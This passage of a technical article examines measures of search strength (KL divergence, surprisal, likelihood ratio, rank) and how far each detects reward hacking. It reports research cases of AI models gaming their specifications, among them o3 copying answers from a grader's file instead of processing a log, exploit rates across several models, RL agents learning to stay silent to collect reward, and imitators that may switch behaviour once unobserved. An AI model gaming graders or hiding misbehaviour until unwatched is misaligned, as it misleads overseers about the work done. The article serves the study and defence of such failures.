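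Comparing rank across tasks can still be informative. Suppose the base model writes an honest passing program only once in 100,000 attempts on a harder task, but still writes an exploit once in 1,000. Passing programs now have a rank of 6.9 nats, and 99% of them are exploits. The rank is higher because passing honestly is harder, and the increase is a sign of danger here because exploiting the test is no harder than before.

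### Rank depends on the reference distribution

The same output can have very different ranks under different base distributions. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who shuffled a book's letters at random would need vastly more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. If the base distribution were random letters, any readable play would have an enormous rank, mostly because it is in English.

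*Measuring Optimization Power* says that people give little credit for "obvious" solutions because their own minds find them without apparent effort. In effect, they take a certain level of intelligence for granted and measure only what goes beyond it. Using a language model as P has the same effect, because the rank then leaves out what the model could easily do without a search.

This makes sense for studying search, but a low rank doesn't mean that an output is safe. A model that has learned to exploit the test in the last example might write a passing exploit half the time and an honest passing program 1% of the time. A passing program would then have a rank of only 0.7 nats, but 98% of passing programs would be exploits.

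The score matters as much as the reference distribution. Yudkowsky asks how we can know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips isn't exactly what some mind wanted. Under a score that rewards only that string, it has a rank of 20.8 nats. He answers that describing a goal also takes information, and that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description. Specifying those 30 flips takes 30 bits, which is also 20.8 nats, so attributing the goal doesn't shorten the description. The problem doesn't arise when the designer fixed the specification before the search.

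### Tail areas and trials

Yudkowsky also claims that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on his post objects that this repeats a well-known mistake with p-values. Rank uses the probability of doing *at least* this well, which includes outcomes that never happened. The commenter prefers the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimiser. For example, if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

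Best-of-100 gives a similar result. An output with a rank of 2 nats is in the top 14%, but its likelihood ratio is about 1/18,000, because the best of 100 draws is almost never that low. The output is therefore strong evidence that best-of-100 did not produce it, even though its rank alone might look like mild evidence of a search.

The commenter concedes that rank may work if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. This is easy to check. Without a search, a rank of r has probability density e⁻ʳ. If a search is equally likely to produce any rank from 0 to K, the density is 1/K, and the log likelihood ratio is

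ln ((1/K)/e⁻ʳ) = r − ln K.

Under this assumption, the evidence for a search is the rank minus a constant, ln K. With K = 13.8, a rank of 6.9 nats gives about 4.3 nats of evidence. The objection therefore holds for a known search such as best-of-100, but rank is a reasonable substitute when the auditor has no idea how strong the search might have been.

Other commenters object that the measure doesn't account for effort. One points out that it leaves out the number of trials. Another compares climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a mountain range. If both landscapes are the same size and both goals are equally rare, the two tasks get the same rank, although the second seems to need a more powerful optimiser.

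Yudkowsky replies that he isn't trying to measure effort, because what is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another. A program can now play perfect checkers mechanically, and he argues that a measure of effort would oddly imply that playing checkers needs no optimisation power.

Once best-of-n has returned a plan, the number of trials can be left out when judging whether the plan is an exploit, because n adds no information beyond the plan's score. Before the search runs there is no score, so a designer deciding how many candidates to draw needs the upper bound on the probability of returning an exploit, which is n times the base exploit rate.

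## Cases in which each measure misjudges the risk

A measure that helps a designer decide whether to run a search may be useless to an auditor examining the returned plan, and vice versa. The designer wants to know how likely the search is to return an exploit, while the auditor wants to know how suspicious that particular plan is.

In the million-plan example, before a best-of-100 search runs, the chance that it selects an exploit is 9.5%. Afterwards, we can tell from the selected plan's rank whether it is an exploit. The KL divergence is 3.6 nats whether or not the plan is an exploit.

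Before the run, KL divergence and a cap on the likelihood ratio can each limit the exploit rate if the designer knows how often the base model produces exploits. Surprisal and rank describe a particular output, so the designer can at most predict their averages beforehand. After the run, KL divergence has the same value for every plan, so it cannot distinguish between them. Surprisal, rank and the likelihood ratio can differ between plans, but they help the auditor only if exploits tend to have different values from honest plans.

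### A small divergence with an extreme output

Developers add a KL penalty during fine-tuning in the hope of keeping the model to outputs whose value the score measures accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely at this. The paper treats the score as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and shows that whether the penalty fails depends on how often very large errors occur.

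A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. A bell curve is one example. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than every such exponential, as 1/t³ does.

Suppose the base model's scores have a heavy tail and an average of zero. Pick a target average score c and a much higher threshold t. Then raise the total probability of the outputs that score above t to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities, and scale down the probabilities of all the other outputs to compensate. The outputs above t contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the average, so for large t the new average is about c or higher.

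If w is the base model's chance of scoring above t, the divergence is

KL = (c/t) ln ((c/t)/w) + (1 − c/t) ln ((1 − c/t)/(1 − w)).

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) ln (1/w), and with a heavy tail ln (1/w) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero while the average score stays at c or above, however large c is. Here are the figures for c = 10, with a light tail for comparison:

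| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after the change | KL with a heavy tail, w = 1/t³ (nats) | KL with a light tail, w = e^(−t) (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

When the score has a light tail, no construction can raise the average score much while keeping the divergence small. Kwa and colleagues prove that any limit on the divergence then also limits the average score, and that the average returns to the base model's as the divergence goes to zero.

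The argument also applies to language models because the construction multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its score. The divergence between the two distributions of texts therefore equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values do not, the average score can rise without limit while the average true value ends up no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

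At t = 1,000 with the heavy tail, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. Yet the search makes each extreme output ten million times as likely (a log ratio of 16.1 nats), and every such output has a rank above 20.7 nats. The divergence still limits how often these outputs appear. Solving the two-outcome inequality from the section on KL divergence exactly gives a limit of 1%, which is the true rate.

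KL divergence doesn't measure how much damage each extreme output does. If each one costs a million dollars, the expected loss per run is a tenth of a cent for the base model and $10,000 for the search. A cap on the likelihood ratio would have prevented this increase.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example with a real model. They searched for token sequences that would get a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one they found had a surprisal of 1,339.70 nats under the chatbot Llama 2-chat. It had at most 133 tokens, so it averaged at least ten nats per token, compared with the one nat assumed earlier for ordinary text. Suppose that a search returns this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise samples from Llama. Then

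KL ≈ 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 × 1,335.1 ≈ 13.35 nats.

If the search always returned the sequence, the divergence would be 1,340 nats. If it returned the sequence once in a thousand runs, the divergence would be 1.3 nats. The sequence's own surprisal is the same in both cases.

This sequence would be a poor way to exploit the reward model. It scored 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33, so using it 1% of the time raises the average by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues note that sampling only from high-scoring texts would raise the average far more at the same divergence.

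### Light tails and independent errors

Heavy-tailed errors can also cause searches without a KL penalty to fail. Kwa and colleagues consider a search that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, like the threshold search of Beirami and colleagues. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always comes from an enormous error, and outputs with such errors are of ordinary quality.

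Here, "catastrophic" means only that the search achieves nothing. The search would do harm only if large errors went together with bad outputs.

Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. If they are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then raising the threshold raises the average true value without limit. This theorem requires a tail even lighter than the usual definition does, because the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 must become negligible relative to the chance that it exceeds t as t grows. Under similar assumptions, weakening a KL penalty has the same effect.

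To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores given by two reward models, Starling and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama. Starling's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models' scores are probably light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too.

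But 16,000 texts show little about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, a rank of 9.7 nats, and the danger in the construction comes from much rarer outputs. The search for high-scoring sequences was meant to reach further into the tail, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could not rule out a heavy tail.

The independence assumption is the weaker part of the reassurance. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice, which they use to explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall as the score rises. They also give a counterexample to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors aren't enough. In it, true value follows a bell curve around zero. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors that average zero but vary widely, and all other outputs have no error. As the score threshold rises, the outputs that reach it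 come almost entirely from the middle range, so their average true value stops improving. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of this average at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because an output near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold.

Putting upper and lower limits on the score removes heavy tails, but it can also hide important differences between extreme outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with a capped score could rate a ruinous loss no worse than a large one.

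### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

The exploit in the construction above is extremely rare under the base model. A different problem arises when the base model gives an exploit more probability than the designer expects. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study base models that imitate people the designer trusts. Keeping a search close to such a model is supposed to keep it close to what those people would do.

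Suppose that there are two possible actions, and that the trusted people never take one of them but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the standard that training uses. Plain sampling from the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite because the samples include an action that the people never take.

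Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal imitator must make errors of this kind. Their imitator predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe how the people behave. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more. As data arrive, weight shifts toward the programs that predict them well. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

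Any program in the mixture can be given an extra instruction to do whatever maximises the score once event E has happened. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data observed before then cannot change their relative weights. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Every program in the mixture has such an altered version, so the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

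A rough analogy is a shop assistant who has always worked under supervision. The assistant's record fits "always honest" and "honest until first left alone" equally well. The only reason to consider the second less likely is that its description is longer.

When E happens, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the score-maximising behaviour. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This is the core of the paper's Theorem 1, which holds for any scoring rule, any event that has not yet happened and any target score below the best achievable. Δ is a small constant plus the combined length of the shortest programs for the scoring rule, a test for whether E has happened, and a number used to determine when the program has found a good enough strategy.

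Before E, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds nothing to the divergence. If Δ were 100 bits, everything the agent does after E would add at most 69 nats, however long it continues. An ordinary 500-token text has a surprisal of about 500 nats.

More training data helps very little. Events that become familiar can no longer serve as triggers, so Δ has to grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so "the clock reaches step T" remains a simple event for some T far in the future.

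None of this contradicts the earlier KL limit on exploits, which depends on the base model's exploit rate. A designer who instead uses the rate among the trusted people, which may be zero, will get a limit that is far too low.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent started from the same model and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

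By design, the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. One of the 10-nat runs was discarded because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. The student tended to answer silence with silence, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fitted into one conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not make this switch and was silent less consistently.

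Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability to further empty turns, so each one added very little.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better teacher:

| Comparison | Preferred | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---:|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral | 84.7% |
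| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral | 88.7% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat | 82.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the budget halves the divergence per token, but this did not bring the agent's rate of empty replies closer to Mixtral's. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

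They also argue that the agents had moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, a behaviour that occurs once in 22,026 conversations needs a divergence of 10 nats to become certain. They did not count how often teachers in the training data repeatedly say nothing, but guess that even one in 22,000 conversations is implausible. Training data from the web may well contain blank templates and broken transcripts, which would make silence more common there than among real teachers.

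Ten nats is also a large KL divergence for best-of-n, which needs around 60,000 draws to reach it. A designer who knew that Mixtral produced silent teachers once in 22,000 conversations would not have expected a 10-nat budget to prevent them. The experiment is better evidence that designers don't know such rates than that a KL limit fails when they do know them.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no computer can run, and Mixtral is only loosely similar to it. Their theory assumes that strategies which nearly maximise the score are simple because they nearly maximise it. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, because silence is simple regardless of the score. The theorem proves that a suitable strategy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it, and nobody can calculate Δ for a real model.

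### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model. Their alternative imitator keeps a set of the most credible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three programs give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that a person chooses the action instead.

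If the set contains the program that truly describes the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Any search then diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the people, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from them. The set can be made large enough to keep the true program with any probability below 1. Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

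Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might omit an important possibility. Even an ideal version would sometimes need to stop and wait for a person, and staying close to human behaviour would limit how far it could surpass human performance.

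Total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is a worse alternative to KL divergence. Under a limit on that distance, the best-scoring search moves probability only towards actions that maximise the score, even when the base model imitates people perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base model gives zero probability.

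### A base model that already exploits

Some models exploit flawed specifications often enough that exploits appear without any search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as analysing server logs or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. The models had one attempt at each task.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It instead listed the files in the task folder, found one that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two steps.

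A rate ε corresponds to ln (1/ε) nats, which is the KL divergence of a search that returns only exploits. A rate of 5%, for example, is 3.0 nats. The harder tasks in the table offer the same shortcuts but require more honest work:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | In nats | Exploit rate, harder tasks | In nats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 2.0 | 22.3% | 1.5 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 2.1 | 19.6% | 1.6 |
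| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 3.1 | 9.7% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 5.1 | 3.9% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none seen | at least 4.3 | 1.2% | 4.4 |

The samples were small. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the 95% confidence interval on standard tasks runs from 10.0% to 18.5%, or 2.3 to 1.7 nats. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval is about 1.3%, which gives the 4.3 nats in the table. Thaman also counts some runs whose final answer was correct, such as the copied log identifiers, so the rates don't measure only failed work. But the detector may have missed unfamiliar kinds of exploits.

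A single o3 run involves no selection among outputs, so its KL divergence from o3 is zero and its likelihood ratio is 1, yet the exploit rate is 11.8%. Surprisal does not reliably identify the exploits either, because they are ordinary samples from the model. Rank is just as uninformative when the score is pass-or-fail, because about 88% of o3's runs passed, which gives every passing run a rank of only 0.13 nats.

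Limits on search don't help much with such a model. At o3's rate, the cap on the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit exceeds 100% with nine or more draws. Diverging from the model's distribution could even make the results safer. A search that reliably rejected exploits and returned everything else would have a divergence of −ln 0.882 ≈ 0.13 nats, while one that returned only exploits would have a divergence of 2.1 nats.

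Reinforcement learning may partly explain these high rates. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from example answers. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Every leading model they tested exploited the specification in most of their eight settings, which included sales and customer service as well as programming.

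If an auditor uses the trained model as P, the measurement excludes all of this increase. Using the earlier model as P would include it, but the earlier model also has some exploit rate.

The rate of exploits varies so much between tasks that a single figure for a model can mislead. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported on an early version of o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of software tasks, a surprisal of 5.0 nats. On a set of AI research tasks, exploits were more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%, or no more than 1.2 nats. On one of those tasks, the model eventually exploited the scoring in every run, which is 0 nats. METR suggests that exploits were more common on the research tasks because the model could read the whole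 scoring function, though those tasks were also harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted flaws, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR did not publish a percentage, so the rate can't be converted into nats. It estimated that the model completes half of tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

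Fixing the environment changes ε directly. Thaman restricted access to files and made the grading stricter, which cut the average exploit rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8% and so raised the surprisal of an exploit from 2.7 to 4.8 nats. The share of tasks completed barely changed. For best-of-10, this lowers the cap on the exploit rate from 65% to 8% without restricting the search. *SpecBench* (2026) compared three search strategies for coding agents, and the choice of strategy affected exploitation less than the capability of the underlying model did.

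### Six cases and four measures

The table below lists these cases with three from earlier sections. A "miss" is a low value despite a real danger, and a "false alarm" is a high value, or a needlessly high limit, where the danger is small or absent.

For the imitator, the table assumes a deterministic strategy and a small Δ. All four values are then at most 0.69Δ nats, since rank never exceeds surprisal. Move 37 has the same value on all four measures if AlphaGo would always have played it in that position and scored every other move lower. The pass/fail row assumes very many draws.

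| Case | KL divergence | Surprisal | Likelihood ratio (log) | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme output returned 1% of the time, heavy tail | Miss (0.15 nats) | Can miss in a long text | Warns (16.1 nats) | Warns (over 20.7 nats) |
| Simple exploit that an imitator can't rule out | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| One run of a model that already exploits (o3) | Miss (0 nats) | Miss | Miss (0 nats) | Miss (0.13 nats) |
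| Search that always returns one harmless plan | False alarm (13.8 nats) | Cannot tell (13.8 nats for every plan) | False alarm (13.8 nats) | Correct (0.7 nats) |
| Move 37 | False alarm (9.2 nats) | False alarm (9.2 nats) | False alarm (9.2 nats) | False alarm (9.2 nats) |
| Pass/fail test with 9.1% exploits among passing programs | False alarm (allows 75%) | Depends on the programs | Correct limit before the run (9.1%), cannot tell afterwards | Cannot tell (4.5 nats for every passing program) |

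## Experiments on search, divergence and exploitation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as a search moves away from the base model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used search to maximise a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true reward. In most runs the base model was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters.

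The true reward rose at first and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base model's average reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. For best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If the peak were at 2 nats (about 19 draws), the gain would be gone at 8 nats (about 8,100 draws). For reinforcement learning, the reward returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, or at about 7.4 times the divergence.

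Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). This is good evidence that the decline is regular for one method and one set-up. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the base model, because its slope there is infinite.

### KL divergence as a common scale

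Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of 10 nats could therefore be past the point where answer quality peaks for best-of-n, but well before that point for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

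The two methods looked more alike on a plot of true reward against the small reward model's score. An output's rank rises with its score, so this result supports using rank as the common scale. However, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the true reward and the score, and later reached a higher true reward. If both methods had only reweighted the base model's outputs by score, outputs with the same score would have been equally good on average. Reinforcement learning may have done more than this, but the mismatch could also arise because two methods with the same average score can differ in how widely their scores vary.

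Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the small model's score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the true reward. The penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence whether the base model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

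*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

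Beirami and colleagues' correction to the best-of-n formula also affects the horizontal axis of the 2022 curves, because Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from that formula instead of measuring it. The difference is negligible for long answers, which rarely repeat across samples.

### A decline that random errors can't explain

Some loss is unavoidable whenever a score contains errors. Suppose that the score is the true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves, with variances V and W. Among outputs whose score is s above average, the true value is on average

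s × V/(V + W)

above its own average. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real.

But half of a growing number also grows, so under these assumptions more search always improves the true reward. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so their reward models' errors must violate at least one of the assumptions. Kwa and colleagues attribute such declines to errors that aren't independent of true value.

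### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* replaces KL divergence with a measure that gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. Let C be the average likelihood ratio over the search's outputs:

C = Σ Q(x) × Q(x)/P(x).

Subtracting 1 from C gives the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm in KL divergence makes an output that is a million times more likely count only twice as much as one that is a thousand times more likely.

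Suppose that the reward model's error, squared and averaged over the base model's outputs, is s². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the search's outputs is then at most

s√C.

Conversely, the paper proves that any method of drawing and scoring candidates in some cases falls short of a good alternative policy by at least a quarter of s√C, where C is calculated for that alternative. So a reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs can't guarantee good results if the best outputs are very rare under the base model.

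The same inequality limits exploits. If we count an error of 1 for each exploit and 0 for everything else, s² is the base model's exploit rate, and the search's exploit rate is at most √(C × base exploit rate). For best-of-n, C is about n²/(2n − 1). Here are best-of-100 and the rigged search from the million-plan example, which have the same KL divergence:

| Search | KL divergence (nats) | C | Limit from KL | Limit from C | True exploit rate |
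|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 50 | 62% | 22% | 9.5% |
| Rigged search | 3.6 | 384 | 62% | 62% | 62% |

C distinguishes the two searches, though for best-of-100 the largest ratio still gives a tighter cap, 10%. C also detects the heavy-tailed construction of Kwa and colleagues, which at a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a C of about 100,000.

Under a KL penalty, the best likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the score, whereas under a chi-squared divergence penalty it is zero below some score and then rises linearly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* approximates the distribution that results from the chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling, accepting each candidate with a probability that depends on its score. The penalty sets the strength of the search, so adding candidates past a certain point hardly changes the result.

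The experiments on GSM8K agreed with this. For several base models, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of the chi-squared method did not fall. However, Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N was usually more accurate or needed fewer samples. The chi-squared method therefore mainly helps people who don't know how many samples to draw.

### When more draws begin to hurt

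*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tries to find that stopping point, which it calls the hacking threshold. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs that score above a fraction u of the base model's outputs. The average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹, using the density from the section on KL divergence. Its rate of change as n grows is

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du.

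The factor 1 + n ln u is negative when u is below e^(−1/n) and positive when u is above it, so increasing n moves probability from outputs below that point to outputs above it. At n = 100, the dividing point is the 99th percentile. Drawing more candidates helps as long as the outputs that gain probability are better on average than the ones that lose it, and at the threshold the two groups are equally good on average.

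The paper states a theorem that the true reward, as a function of n, changes direction at most once, whatever r(u) is. That is too strong. Suppose that plans in the lower half by score are good, plans from the 50th to the 90th percentile are bad, the next 9.9% are good, and the top 0.1% are exploits. Best-of-n then returns a good plan with probability 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ:

| Number of draws (n) | Chance of a good plan |
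|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 45 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% |

The chance falls, rises and falls again. A designer who tested between 3 and 45 draws would see steady improvement after an early dip, and would wrongly conclude from the theorem that the chance could not decline later. The claim does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once.

HedgeTune finds the threshold by using a calibration sample of outputs with known true rewards to solve for the point where the rate of change is zero. One experiment used 60,000 answers that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave to a single prompt. The researchers deliberately made the score misleading, so that a higher score meant a lower true reward among the top-scoring answers. When the top 5% of answers were affected, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards.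 The experiment tests whether tuning works on a known flaw and does not measure how common such flaws are.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, they added 25% random noise to the labels. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found settings near the peak. Where the small model consistently disagreed with the larger one, it was best not to search at all.

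A calibration sample can miss rare exploits. If the base model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a sample of 12,600 includes one only about 1% of the time. A search over far more candidates than the sample contains could still select an exploit at a point where the calibration looked fine.

### Comparing states instead of actions

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study agents that act over many steps by following a policy (a rule for choosing actions). They call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Optimising the score counts as reward hacking if the true reward ends up below the base policy's. A reasonable proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the base policy hardly ever reaches.

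Their remedy also uses chi-squared divergence, but it compares how often two policies visit each state and action, rather than the choices they make in a given state. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps. At the first step, the base policy enters a certain room once in a thousand runs, and any policy that enters stays there until the end. A second policy always enters and otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence between their choices is 6.9 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.007 nats per step. But the second policy spends 100% of its time in the room, compared with 0.1% for the base policy, so the KL divergence between the states they visit is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

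This policy would incur almost no penalty on its average divergence per step, but it would incur a noticeable one on its total divergence over the run. By the data-processing inequality, that total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distributions of states visited. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommended watching the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. When a language model writes one answer to one prompt and the whole answer counts as a single action, comparing states and actions is the same as comparing actions.

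Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human preferences. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The score was the vehicles' average speed, and the true reward fell as total commute time rose. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. In all four tasks, training on the score alone broke the correlation and left the true reward below that of the base policy.

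Penalising divergence from the base policy in the states visited prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy in all four tasks. With penalties on actions, it was hard in some tasks to find a strength that prevented reward hacking but still allowed a worthwhile improvement. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the chosen strength than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward.

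A policy might visit too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' states apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of states from each policy, the odds it assigns to a state having come from the new policy estimate the likelihood ratio. The estimate is least reliable for states that neither policy visited during training, which could include the most dangerous ones.

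### Penalising unfamiliar answers

All these remedies restrict the search as a whole. The strangeness penalty of Yu and colleagues, introduced earlier, acts on each candidate separately. Their full results were:

| Benchmark | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at 512 candidates |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
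| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

KL divergence can't explain these differences. The penalty only changes the score that best-of-n uses to select an answer, and for long answers the divergence of best-of-n doesn't depend on that score. All the searches with 512 candidates therefore have a divergence of about 5.2 nats and a largest likelihood ratio of about 512, but their accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, ranged from 1.7% to 22.1%.

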